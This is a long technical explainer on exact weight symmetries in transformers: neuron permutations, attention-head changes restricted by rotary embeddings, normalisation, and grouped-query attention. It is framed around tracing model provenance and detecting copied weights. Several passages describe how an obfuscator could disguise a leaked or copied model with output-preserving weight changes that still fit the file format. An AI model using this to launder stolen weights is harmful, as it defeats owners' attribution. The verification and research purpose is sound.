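# How RoPE, LayerNorm and gated MLPs limit the exact weight symmetries of transformers

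## What is an exact weight symmetry, and why does it matter for tracing a model?

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. An exact weight symmetry is a change to those numbers that leaves the network's output the same for every input, in exact arithmetic. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, have so many of these symmetries that two weight files can differ in almost every entry and still hold the same model. The symmetries a transformer has depend on how it tracks the order of words, how it rescales its internal vectors, and which non-linear function its feed-forward layers use. Engineers use these symmetries to compress or merge models, but the symmetries also make it harder to compare two weight files and find out whether one model derives from the other.

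The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), where θ is the full set of weights, g the change and x the input. The equation must hold for every change of the given kind, every setting of the weights and every input. If two changes satisfy it, so does making one after the other, and so does reversing either one. Mathematicians call such a set a group, and a component's symmetry group is the set of all its output-preserving changes of one kind.

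Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes the numbers in a model's weight file but not the function the model computes. For example, a small layer might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, where each neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 5, and the second has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight 7. For the input (1, 1), the neurons compute 3 and 2, so the output is 5·3 + 7·2 = 29. Swapping the neurons puts (3, −1) before (1, 2) and 7 before 5 in the file. All six entries change, but the output is still 7·2 + 5·3 = 29, and the two versions agree on every other input too. Swapping only the incoming weights would change the output to 31. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function.

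### A Llama-style block, step by step

According to *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), Meta's LLaMA models differ from the original transformer by using rotary position embeddings, applying RMSNorm before each sublayer, and using SwiGLU in their feed-forward layers. Many open models share these features.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix has one column of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary (d is 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). A token's column is the starting value of its residual stream, the d-dimensional vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each block then does two things to the stream.

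Attention comes first and moves information between tokens. The block normalises the stream, and each attention head multiplies the result, x, by three matrices to get a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The head scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. The matrix W_O maps the joined outputs of all heads back to d numbers, which the block adds to the stream.

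The block then normalises the stream again and applies the feed-forward layer, or MLP, to each token separately. For a token's normalised vector x, the MLP computes W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The block adds this result to the stream too. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

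These matrices fall into two groups. The readers (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up and the unembedding) take the stream as input, and the writers (the embedding, W_O and W_down) add to it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, gives the rule for each. If the stream x is replaced by Ux, for some invertible matrix U, every writer W must become UW so that its contribution is in the new coordinates. Every reader W must become WU⁻¹ so that its output stays the same, since WU⁻¹Ux = Wx. (Vectors here are columns. Sweeney, like most code, uses rows, which transposes every matrix.) Inside a head, A denotes a change to queries and keys, and B denotes a change to values.

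Four components decide which U, A and B are possible.

RoPE, the rotary position embedding, encodes token positions by grouping the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Translution* (2025) credits it to the RoFormer paper by Su and colleagues. In a head with n coordinates, pair i rotates by 10,000^(−2i/n) radians per token, so the first pair (i = 0) rotates by one radian per token and each later pair rotates more slowly. If R(t) is the matrix of these rotations at position t, the score for a query at position m and a key at position n′ is (R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n′)k) = qᵀR(n′ − m)k, which depends on the tokens' relative position, not their absolute positions. RoPE does not rotate values.

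LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from each coordinate and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, γ, and usually adds a learned bias, β. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1) before the gain and bias.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, without first subtracting the mean, and then applies the gain. The same vector (3, 1) has root mean square √5 ≈ 2.24, and dividing by it gives about (1.34, 0.45). RMSNorm and LayerNorm coincide when the mean is zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that centering contributes little to LayerNorm's success, and reported comparable performance with 7% to 64% less running time.

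The usual feed-forward layer has two matrices with one activation between them, while SwiGLU has three matrices. It applies the activation SiLU to W_gate x, multiplies the result elementwise by W_up x, and then applies W_down. SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) found that SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.997 with ReLU to 1.944 in a model of matched size, but offered no explanation for the improvement.

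### What passes through the steps between matrices

In y = W₂ s(W₁x), a fixed step s sits between two weight matrices. If we replace W₁ with GW₁, where G is an invertible matrix, s receives Gz instead of z = W₁x. If one fixed invertible matrix G′ satisfies s(Gz) = G′s(z) for every z, then replacing W₂ with W₂G′⁻¹ cancels the change and leaves y the same. Zhao and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If no single G′ works for every z, W₂ would need different corrections for different inputs, which one matrix can't provide. Each non-linear or position-dependent step therefore limits which changes of basis leave the output unchanged.

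The filters vary a good deal in strictness. Zhao and colleagues list these among others:

| Step between the two matrices | Changes that pass |
|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix, the group GL(n) |
| a rescaling that depends only on the vector's length | rotations and reflections, the group O(n) |
| ReLU | reorderings, and a positive factor for each neuron |
| tanh | reorderings, and a sign flip for each neuron |

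ReLU and SiLU have similar graphs but allow different weight symmetries. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. With ReLU, the network's output stays the same. For example, an activation input of 1 becomes 10, ReLU returns 10, and the outgoing weight scales it back to 1. With SiLU, the same edit changes the network, because SiLU(1) is 0.73 while SiLU(10)/10 is 1.00.

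In a transformer, the step between W_V and W_O is a weighted average over tokens. This step is linear, so any invertible matrix B can be applied to the values and undone in W_O without changing the output. In a plain attention head, queries and keys can also be transformed by any invertible matrix A, because (Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk. RoPE rotates the queries and keys before the dot product, so only matrices A that commute with its rotations remain symmetries. In the residual stream, any invertible change of basis U would be a symmetry if normalisation didn't restrict the choice.

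A change that passes all the filters certainly leaves the model's outputs unchanged. It is harder to tell whether the filters miss other equivalent weight settings, and the survey reports complete answers only for simpler networks, such as those with tanh activations under certain conditions. Sweeney states that his theorem covers changes that follow the reader and writer rules, not every pair of weight settings with equal outputs.

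### Exact, accidental and approximate

Exchanging neurons is an exact symmetry for any weights. Other changes are exact only if the weights happen to meet a special condition. If the two neurons in the earlier example had the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights would matter, so 5 and 7 could become 0 and 12, or −3 and 15. Similarly, if two coordinates of the stream had equal gains in every normalisation layer, a rotation could mix them. Sweeney adds that nearly equal gains do not give an exact symmetry. Training very rarely produces weights that meet such conditions exactly, and weights that don't are called generic.

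Some weight changes only come close to preserving a model's output. By its textbook formula, RMSNorm returns the same vector for x and 2x, so doubling every writer should have no effect. But real code adds a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, so the doubled model's output differs very slightly from the original's. Changes that preserve the output only on a given batch of data, or only on average, are not exact symmetries either, and Zhao and colleagues define them separately.

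Computers store weights with limited precision, so even an exact symmetry changes the logits slightly in practice. Sweeney applied random admissible relabelings to seven models in 32-bit arithmetic, and the largest change in any logit was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. He also applied independent sign flips to GPT-2, whose LayerNorm does not admit them, and logits moved by as much as 105.8. The two changes differ by about six orders of magnitude, so rounding error is easy to distinguish from a broken symmetry in these tests.

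### Changes that fit the file, and changes that need new code

A rewritten model is most useful to someone hiding its origin if it still loads in the same software, but some changes that preserve its output exactly prevent this. For example, the model file stores an RMSNorm gain as a list of d numbers, which act as the diagonal entries of a matrix. If we rotate a two-dimensional stream with gains (1, 2) by 45 degrees, the gain must become the matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) to keep the output the same. A list of two numbers can't store the off-diagonal entries of that matrix.

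Folding gets around this by multiplying the gain into the layers that read the normalised output and setting the stored gains to 1, after which the stream can be rotated freely. With RMSNorm, the result still fits the original checkpoint format if each of those layers has its own weights to absorb the gain. LayerNorm needs an extra step. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as an RMSNorm preceded by a centering matrix and folds that matrix into neighbouring layers, which makes rotation possible. The converted model computes the same function, but its configuration must name a different normalisation. The paper also notes that U may be rectangular, with more rows than columns, which gives an equivalent model with a wider stream and so matrices of different shapes.

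Sweeney mainly distinguishes changes that keep the normalization gains as trained from changes that first absorb them, because he wants to carry lists of individual coordinates from one model to another, which a dense rotation makes impossible. For provenance, the file format matters more, since a suspect file that declares an unusual architecture would draw scrutiny that a Llama file with shuffled weights would not.

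### Why a verifier needs the list

Model weights sometimes leak, and people sometimes release other teams' models under new names. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. Later that year, the team behind Llama3-V withdrew its model after critics showed that it was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without attribution.

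A verifier can't reliably detect such a copy by measuring how far apart the entries of the two files are, because a careful obfuscator can rearrange them. Coordinate 17 of the original may be minus coordinate 203 of the copy, to use Sweeney's example. In *SELF*, a 2025 method for fingerprinting models, a coordinated permutation of the whole model substantially altered the query and key weights but moved the logits by only 8.21 × 10⁻⁵. The verifier therefore has to know which differences carry no information, and the obfuscator can produce exactly those without losing any quality. Heavier edits such as fine-tuning or pruning change the function, so they risk harming the quality that made the model worth copying.

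Applying these symmetries also takes little compute. Fernandez and colleagues used them for the opposite purpose, to mark each customer's copy of a model with its own pattern of permutations, scalings and head rotations. On two ordinary server processors and no GPU, permuting a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took 3.5 seconds, and the slowest of the three operations took 106 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter version. They concede that a customer who knows the method can apply fresh changes of the same kind. The owner could then still establish that the file is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it.

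Some evidence of a model's origin can survive these changes. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares products of weight matrices in which permutations and scalings cancel, rather than the matrices themselves. To know whether such a product is unaffected by every exact symmetry, a verifier needs the full list of symmetries for the architecture. If the list is incomplete, an obfuscator may be able to use a missing symmetry to alter the product. If it includes changes that aren't symmetries, the verifier discards evidence, for instance by ignoring every difference that some invertible A could explain when RoPE permits only a few such A.

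Other fields use the same list of symmetries. In quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, the method QuaRot rotates a model before rounding it to 4 bits. People who merge two models first have to match up their coordinates, and mistakes can greatly reduce accuracy. When Sweeney moved a small sentiment-classification add-on between two equivalent copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy stayed at 0.944 if he carried over both the reordering and the signs, but fell to 0.523 if he left out the signs. The symmetries may also matter for optimisers, the algorithms that update weights during training. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) report that their optimiser pretrains models 1.3 to 1.35 times faster than the standard AdamW, and they hypothesise that it works because of the rotational symmetries of the residual stream.

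## What can change inside an attention head, and how much of it do rotary embeddings remove?

An attention head uses its four weight matrices in two pairs, W_Q with W_K and W_V with W_O. No other part of the model uses the queries, keys or values, so both matrices in a pair can change as long as their combined result stays the same. Without rotary embeddings, many such changes are possible. RoPE rules out nearly all of them for W_Q and W_K, but none for W_V and W_O.

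### A head without RoPE

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's residual stream and doesn't change the attention formula. If x is the normalised stream vector of the attending token and y that of the token it attends to, the score is (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, up to a constant factor of 1/√d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in a query. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, leaves the score unchanged because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel.

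For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) have the score 3 + 8 = 11. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, 1), and the score is still 9 + 2 = 11. The symmetry group is GL(d_k). Specifying A takes d_k² numbers, which is 4,096 for GPT-2 because its heads have 64 coordinates.

Values have the same kind of freedom, because averaging over tokens is linear. For any invertible B, replacing W_V with BW_V and the head's part of W_O with W_O B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. This adds d_v² free parameters, where d_v is the value dimension and usually equals d_k.

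Each head can have its own A and B. Finally, the heads can be reordered if all four blocks of each head's weights move together, because W_O maps each head's output to the residual stream and the layer adds up the results. Twelve heads have 479,001,600 possible orders. Zhao and colleagues list the same three kinds of change in their survey.

Many papers on this subject call these changes gauge symmetries, a term from particle physics for redundancies in the mathematical description of a system. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) draws the parallel explicitly and argues that the usual way of writing down a transformer removes only part of the redundancy.

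### Does a plain head have any other symmetries?

A proof that this list is complete has to cover every pair of weight settings that compute the same function. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for plain attention. Tran, Vo and colleagues were building Transformer-NFN, a network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts how well that model generalises. It should give the same prediction for any two weight settings that compute the same function, so they needed to know which settings those are.

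A head's output depends on its weights only through two products: M = W_QᵀW_K, which determines the attention scores, and N = W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes. The main lemma is that heads with different M cannot cancel each other. If no two heads share the same M, and their outputs sum to zero for every input of every length, then every N is zero.

If two attention layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a combined list of heads whose outputs always add up to zero. If a head in one layer had an M that no head in the other layer shared, its N would be zero by the lemma, contradicting the theorem's assumption that every N is nonzero. So every head has a partner in the other layer with the same M, and the same reasoning shows that the partners have the same N. The layers therefore contain the same heads, perhaps in a different order.

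The last step is to get from the products back to the matrices. If W_QᵀW_K has rank d_k, the maximum possible, then every factorization of it through d_k dimensions has the form (AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K) for some invertible A. The same argument applied to N gives B.

The theorem assumes that the products have full rank, that the heads are no wider than the stream, and that no two heads in a layer have the same M. Without these assumptions there are more symmetries. Two heads with the same M produce identical attention weights, so any invertible matrix can mix all 2d_v of their value coordinates, whereas B normally acts within each head separately. If W_V has less than full rank, part of W_O receives no input and can hold any numbers. Generic weights have no such coincidences, but someone can create them by hand. For example, setting a head's part of W_O to zero switches the head off, and its queries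 and keys can then be anything.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reached the same group by a different method. They studied infinitesimal symmetries, which are changes that differ from doing nothing by a tiny amount, and found that A and B generate all of them. They also showed that two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key change and the value-output change are independent. They too assume full rank, plus a condition they call head-wise attention controllability.

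They then tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes from outside it produced large errors. This is good evidence that the listed changes work, but weak evidence that the list is complete, because the tests covered only a few of the possible changes outside the group. The claim of completeness rests on the proofs.

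The list isn't complete for a whole model. Wang and Wang write that the symmetries extend to whole architectures, and they give the full model's group as the product of its layers' groups. That group leaves out some changes that preserve the output, such as swapping two neurons in an MLP or reordering the coordinates of the residual stream throughout the model, as Sweeney did.

Their count also supports this. They report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a Transformer Base model with 110 million parameters. A model of that size normally has 12 layers of 12 heads with 64 coordinates each. Every head contributes 2 × 64² = 8,192 redundant dimensions, and 144 heads contribute 1,179,648, so attention accounts for the whole figure. "Complete" therefore covers what can change inside the heads while everything outside them stays fixed. In their 2025 paper, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that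 their group for a full transformer block omits the scaling symmetries of the ReLU MLP and the scalings and sign flips that layer normalisation permits, and they leave the full list to future work.

The number of free parameters in a head also depends on whether biases are counted. Tran and colleagues' formula has no bias vectors, but GPT-2's attention layers do. A key bias b adds the same amount, q·b, to the scores of all the tokens that a query q is compared with, and adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. GPT-2's key biases can therefore take any values without affecting the layer's output. A value bias adds the same vector to the layer's output at every position, because the attention weights sum to one, so adjusting the layer's output bias can cancel any change to it. Together, the key and value biases add 128 free parameters per head to the 8,192.

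### What RoPE leaves of A

With RoPE, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s is xᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K y, where τ = s − t. The matrix R(τ) sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ are no longer adjacent and don't automatically cancel.

To find which changes rotary embeddings still allow, we can replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with CW_K, without assuming any relation between A and C. If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the scores stay the same for all tokens exactly when AᵀR(τ)C = R(τ) for every distance τ. The scores at τ = 0, where R is the identity, aren't enough to show that AᵀC = I. The only token at distance 0 from a given token is itself, so the score there has the form xᵀMx, which doesn't determine all of M. For example, if M has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), xᵀMx is zero for every x. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gets AᵀC =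 I by setting τ = 0.

The conclusion is right, and distances 1 and 2 are enough to reach it:

1. At distance 1, AᵀR(1)C = R(1), so Aᵀ = R(1)C⁻¹R(1)⁻¹.
2. At distance 2, R(2) is R(1)², so AᵀR(1)²C = R(1)². Putting in the expression for Aᵀ and simplifying gives C⁻¹R(1)C = R(1), which means that C commutes with R(1).
3. Every R(t) is a power of R(1), so C commutes with all of them. The equation at distance 1 then reduces to AᵀC = I, so C = A⁻ᵀ.

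The rule for the keys is therefore the same as in a plain head, but A must now commute with every rotary matrix. If it does, so does its inverse transpose. The set of all matrices that commute with the rotary matrices is called their commutant.

We can find the matrices A that commute with RoPE's rotations by cutting A into 2-by-2 blocks, where each block X connects rotary plane j to rotary plane i. RoPE turns these planes by θ_j and θ_i per token, through rotations R_j and R_i. Since A commutes with the rotations, R_i X = X R_j, and the same equation holds for the reverse rotations. A rotation by θ plus its reverse equals 2cos θ times the identity, so adding the two equations gives 2cos θ_i X = 2cos θ_j X. RoPE's angles per token all lie between 0 and 1 radian and no two are equal, so their cosines differ. X must therefore be zero whenever i and j are different planes, which means A can't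 mix planes.

Within a single plane, X has to commute with one rotation. Multiplying out the matrices shows that X must have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), where a and b aren't both zero, so X is a rotation times the positive scale √(a² + b²). Yao and colleagues treat the two coordinates of a plane as one complex number. RoPE multiplies this number by a complex number of length one, and a symmetry can multiply it by any nonzero complex number.

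*Power law graph attention* (2026) calls this algebra classical, and Fernandez and colleagues already worked with the restriction when they designed their watermarks in 2023. The personal blog post *Classifying the RoPE Commutant* describes versions of both steps that its author checked in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The inverse transpose of a rotation by α with scale s is a rotation by the same α with scale 1/s. So in each rotary plane, the only changes RoPE allows are to rotate the queries and keys by the same angle, and to multiply the queries by s while dividing the keys by s.

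### A head with four coordinates

A head with four coordinates has two rotary planes. With RoPE's usual base of 10,000, the first plane turns by 1 radian per token and the second by 0.01 radians. For the query (1, 0, 1, 0) and the key (0, 1, 1, 0) at distance τ, the first plane contributes −sin τ to the score and the second contributes cos(0.01τ). The score is 1 at distance 0 and −sin 1 + cos 0.01 ≈ 0.158 at distance 1.

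The table gives the score after four changes. Each applies an invertible A to the query and A⁻ᵀ to the key, so each is an exact symmetry of a plain head.

| Change | Score at distance 0 | Score at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 0.158 |
| turn the first plane by 90°, double its queries and halve its keys | 1.000 | 0.158 |
| double the first query coordinate and halve the first key coordinate | 1.000 | −0.683 |
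| exchange the two planes | 1.000 | 0.530 |
| reflect the first plane | 1.000 | 1.841 |

The scores at distance 0 never change, because RoPE has no effect there. At distance 1, only the first change leaves the scores the same.

A reflection preserves all lengths and angles, as a rotation does, but it is not a symmetry here because it reverses the direction in which the plane turns. The score that belonged to a key one position later now belongs to a key one position earlier. In the first plane, the query is (1, 0) and the key is (0, 1), and the contribution at distance 1 is −0.841. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate leaves the query unchanged but turns the key into (0, −1), so the contribution becomes +0.841.

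*FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) makes this error in its theorem. Its method rewrites a model before rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits, so that outliers do less damage. It merges a rotation and a scale for each rotary plane into W_Q and W_K, and any invertible matrix for each head into W_V and W_O, which is the freedom derived above. The text describes the blocks for the rotary planes as scaled 2-by-2 rotation matrices, but the theorem allows each block to come from O(2), which also contains reflections, and the example shows that reflections fail. A verifier who took the theorem literally would treat a reflected head as a copy of the original, even though it computes something else.

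In a RoPE head, almost every reordering of the query and key coordinates changes what the head computes. Even if sign changes are allowed, the only exceptions rotate coordinate pairs by multiples of 90 degrees. A 90-degree rotation swaps the two coordinates in a pair and flips the sign of one. Shuffling the query and key coordinates to disguise a head, which works in GPT-2, therefore almost always breaks a Llama model.

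### Is the list complete with RoPE?

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that a RoPE layer has only the symmetries above. Each head can have its own A from the commutant and any invertible B, and the heads can be reordered. Wang and Wang give the same symmetry group.

The proof is structured like the one for plain attention. Each head now has a family of products, W_QᵀR(n)W_K, one for each distance n, and the theorem assumes that the families of any two heads differ for at least one distance. It also assumes that none of these products is zero and that the four weight matrices have full rank. Clearing the denominators of the softmax turns the statement that the heads add up to zero into an equation between sums of polynomials and exponentials. The theory of such sums then implies that the heads are independent. The proof treats distance 0 separately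 and uses only the symmetric part of the product there, which resolves the problem with x = y.

In their formula, every token attends to every other token, whereas language models add a causal mask that hides later tokens. The mask only removes scores, so every change on the list still preserves the output. The theorem doesn't directly rule out extra symmetries in a masked head, though the derivation above still works with distances −1 and −2 in place of 1 and 2.

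Additive position encodings have no such effect. Tran and colleagues point out that the original transformer's sinusoidal encoding only shifts the input of the attention layer, so the symmetries of plain attention stay the same. The same argument applies to GPT-2's learned position vectors.

They also conclude from the smaller group that the same number of weights can describe more functions, because fewer settings are redundant, and they offer this as a theoretical reason why so many models use RoPE. I doubt that it explains much. A head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 128 coordinates and 4 × 4,096 × 128 = 2,097,152 weights, and RoPE removes 16,256 dimensions of redundancy, or 0.8% of the number of weights. RoPE heads also can't compute everything that plain heads can, since a plain head's scores don't depend on distance and a RoPE head's do. "More functions" can therefore only mean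 a family with more dimensions, not one that includes every function a plain head can compute.

### How much freedom is left?

Rotary embeddings reduce the number of free parameters in each head's query-key symmetry from d_k² to d_k, as Wang and Wang note in a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026). Each of the d_k/2 rotation planes keeps one angle and one scale. The value side keeps all d_v² of its parameters. A head with d_k = d_v = 128 therefore goes from 32,768 free parameters to 16,512, about half, even though the query-key side loses more than 99%.

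Some papers give d_k/2 for the query-key side because they cover only changes that preserve lengths, so they count angles and leave out scales. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) describes what RoPE leaves as exactly one rotation per plane, and Bento and Seabra find the same group in *Gauge Quant* (2026). The table shows both counts for a head with 128 coordinates.

| What one counts | Queries and keys | Values and output |
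|---|---|---|
| every exact symmetry, no RoPE | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| rotations only, no RoPE | 8,128 | 8,128 |
| every exact symmetry, with RoPE | 128 | 16,384 |
| rotations only, with RoPE | 64 | 8,128 |

Bento and Seabra's choice makes sense because they look for a convenient basis while the model is still training, and training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Doubling a plane's queries and halving its keys preserves the model's output but changes the penalty, while a rotation changes neither. Bento and Seabra also decided that 64 angles per head were too few to be useful for their purpose, so they did not change the queries and keys.

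Nobody applies weight decay to a finished model, so the scales count when tracing a model's origin. Scaling each plane separately also changes the lengths of keys and the angles between them, which rotations preserve, so those lengths and angles are not properties of the model. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. Doubling the first plane of every key and halving it in every query leaves the model's output unchanged, but it turns these keys into (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0.6.

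Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during long conversations by discarding stored keys whose cosine similarity to other keys is too high. KeyDiff may discard different tokens on two equivalent copies of a model. They don't dispute that it works well in practice, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, because that geometry depends on which copy is used.

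The value side of the head can be changed in the same ways as in GPT-2, and an obfuscator can use all of these changes freely. Both kinds of change also fit the existing file, because they only alter matrices that the model already stores. In models where several query heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group have to change together, as the next section explains.

The smaller group also matters in training. Adam, the most common optimiser, adapts its step size separately for each stored number, so it tends to drift along directions that don't affect the output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) modifies Adam to handle those directions separately, which requires specifying the symmetries. The candidates for an attention head were the full group of rotations, which is right for plain attention, and a smaller group called a torus, which contains only separate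 rotations within each plane and is right for RoPE.

In a RoPE model, using the torus made the network grok sooner at the same weight decay. A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. The result fits the theory, since the full rotation group would make the optimiser treat directions that change the function as if they didn't. But it is one author's result in a small, well-controlled setting, so it is weak evidence about how large models train.

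### Matching two heads

This restriction makes it easier to check whether one attention head is a copy of another. Suppose the original head has query weights W_Q, the suspect head has W′_Q, and nobody has changed the coordinates of the residual stream. If the suspect head is an exact copy, then W′_Q = AW_Q for some A, and we can solve for A because W_Q has full rank. In GPT-2, any invertible A would be acceptable. In a RoPE model, A must be zero outside the 2-by-2 blocks on its diagonal, and each block must be a rotation times a scale. In a head with 128 coordinates, 128 numbers therefore determine all 16,384 entries of A. The keys must also have changed by exactly A⁻ᵀ. Two unrelated heads would almost certainly fail this test.

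A natural measure of failure is how much of A lies outside the commutant. *Power law graph attention* proposes such a measure for a learned matrix in its attention mechanism, where the share outside the commutant indicates how far the attention depends on absolute positions.

The restriction also makes it easier to align two separately trained models. Tran and colleagues do this in two steps. They first pair up the heads using the products of the weight matrices, then look for the A and B that bring each pair as close together as possible. Finding A for plain heads takes gradient descent over all invertible matrices, but for RoPE heads the problem splits into one small problem per plane, each of which requires finding a single number.

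They tested this on small image and text classifiers with six layers and four heads per layer, after reinitialising and retraining the first attention layer. They measured the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights. Pairing up the heads without aligning their insides left 41% to 96% of the original barrier, and aligning the insides as well left 7% to 12%. The models were trained separately and weren't copies of each other, so these results don't measure how well copies can be detected, but they show how much of the apparent distance between two attention layers can come from the choice of coordinates inside the heads.

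The same caution applies to tools made for plain attention. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merge models after rotating the heads of one to match the other, and they allow any rotation of a head's queries and keys. That is correct for the original transformer, which they use, but on a Llama head most of those rotations would change what the head computes.

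### Planes that turn at the same speed, or hardly at all

The derivation used the fact that no two planes turn by the same angle. Yao and colleagues show that if m planes shared a frequency, their symmetry group would be all invertible m-by-m complex matrices, with each plane's two coordinates treated as one complex number. This group has 2m² free numbers instead of 2m. In the four-coordinate head, giving both planes the same frequency would raise the count from 4 to 8, compared with 16 without RoPE. Exchanging the two planes would become a symmetry, but reflecting one of them still wouldn't. Standard RoPE never repeats a frequency, but some models leave part of each head unrotated, which amounts to a shared frequency of zero and is covered in the next section.

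Frequencies that are close but not equal don't give exact symmetries, but the difference can be hard to notice. In a head with 128 coordinates and base 10,000, the slowest plane turns by 10,000^(−126/128) ≈ 0.000115 radians per token. Over the 2,048-token context of the first LLaMA models, this plane turns by 0.24 radians, or 14 degrees. Eleven of the 64 planes turn by less than one radian over the whole context. RoPE does little in these planes, and the head behaves there almost like one without RoPE.

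How much a forbidden change alters the scores depends on which planes it touches. The rotation angles of the two fastest planes differ by 0.134 radians per token, which adds up to nearly half a turn after 23 tokens, so exchanging these planes badly distorts the scores. The two slowest planes differ by only 0.037 radians after 2,048 tokens, and exchanging them changes each plane's contribution to a score by at most 3.7% of the product of its query and key lengths. Reflecting the slowest plane can change its contribution by up to 47% of that product at 2,048 tokens, but by at most 2.3% at 100 tokens. A change that also stretches some directions much more than others can magnify the error.

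Newer models have more slow planes. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 and launched with a context of 8,192 tokens. Its heads also have 128 coordinates. Over the whole context, the slowest plane turns by about one degree, and 20 of the 64 planes turn by less than a radian.

An obfuscator who accepts a small loss of accuracy therefore has more options than the exact count of 128 suggests, because the slow planes of a head can be mixed almost as freely as in GPT-2. The size of the loss depends on how much the head relies on those planes. A verifier who solves for A should expect a clean block structure among the fast planes, but may find a less distinct one among the slow planes. Comparing the two models' outputs on short prompts would be a poor way to detect this mixing, because the error grows roughly in proportion to the distance between tokens. It is about twenty times larger at 2,000 tokens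 than at 100.

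## How do shared keys, query-key normalisation and partly rotated heads change the answer?

Many recent open models no longer use the attention head of the first LLaMA models. Most let several query heads share one set of keys, and many normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Some rotate only part of each head, and DeepSeek's models build keys and values from a compressed vector. We can still use the method of the previous section, which is to find every step between W_Q and W_K and keep the changes that pass through all of them. A RoPE head with 128 coordinates has 128 free parameters in its query-key symmetries, and these variants move that count anywhere from zero to 16,384.

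### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This saves memory during text generation, when the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) calls it the most prevalent form of attention in modern transformers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each key-value head.

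If the shared key matrix becomes A⁻ᵀW_K, all four query matrices have to become AW_Q with the same A, because they share those keys. If the shared value matrix becomes BW_V, all four of the group's blocks in W_O have to be multiplied by B⁻¹. Shirodkar gives this rule for rotations of queries and keys, Bento and Seabra for rotations of values, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) for scales. RoPE restricts A as before, so each group has 128 free numbers for queries and keys and 16,384 for values. A Llama 3 layer therefore has 8 × 16,512 = 132,096 free numbers, a quarter of what it would have if every query head had its own keys and values.

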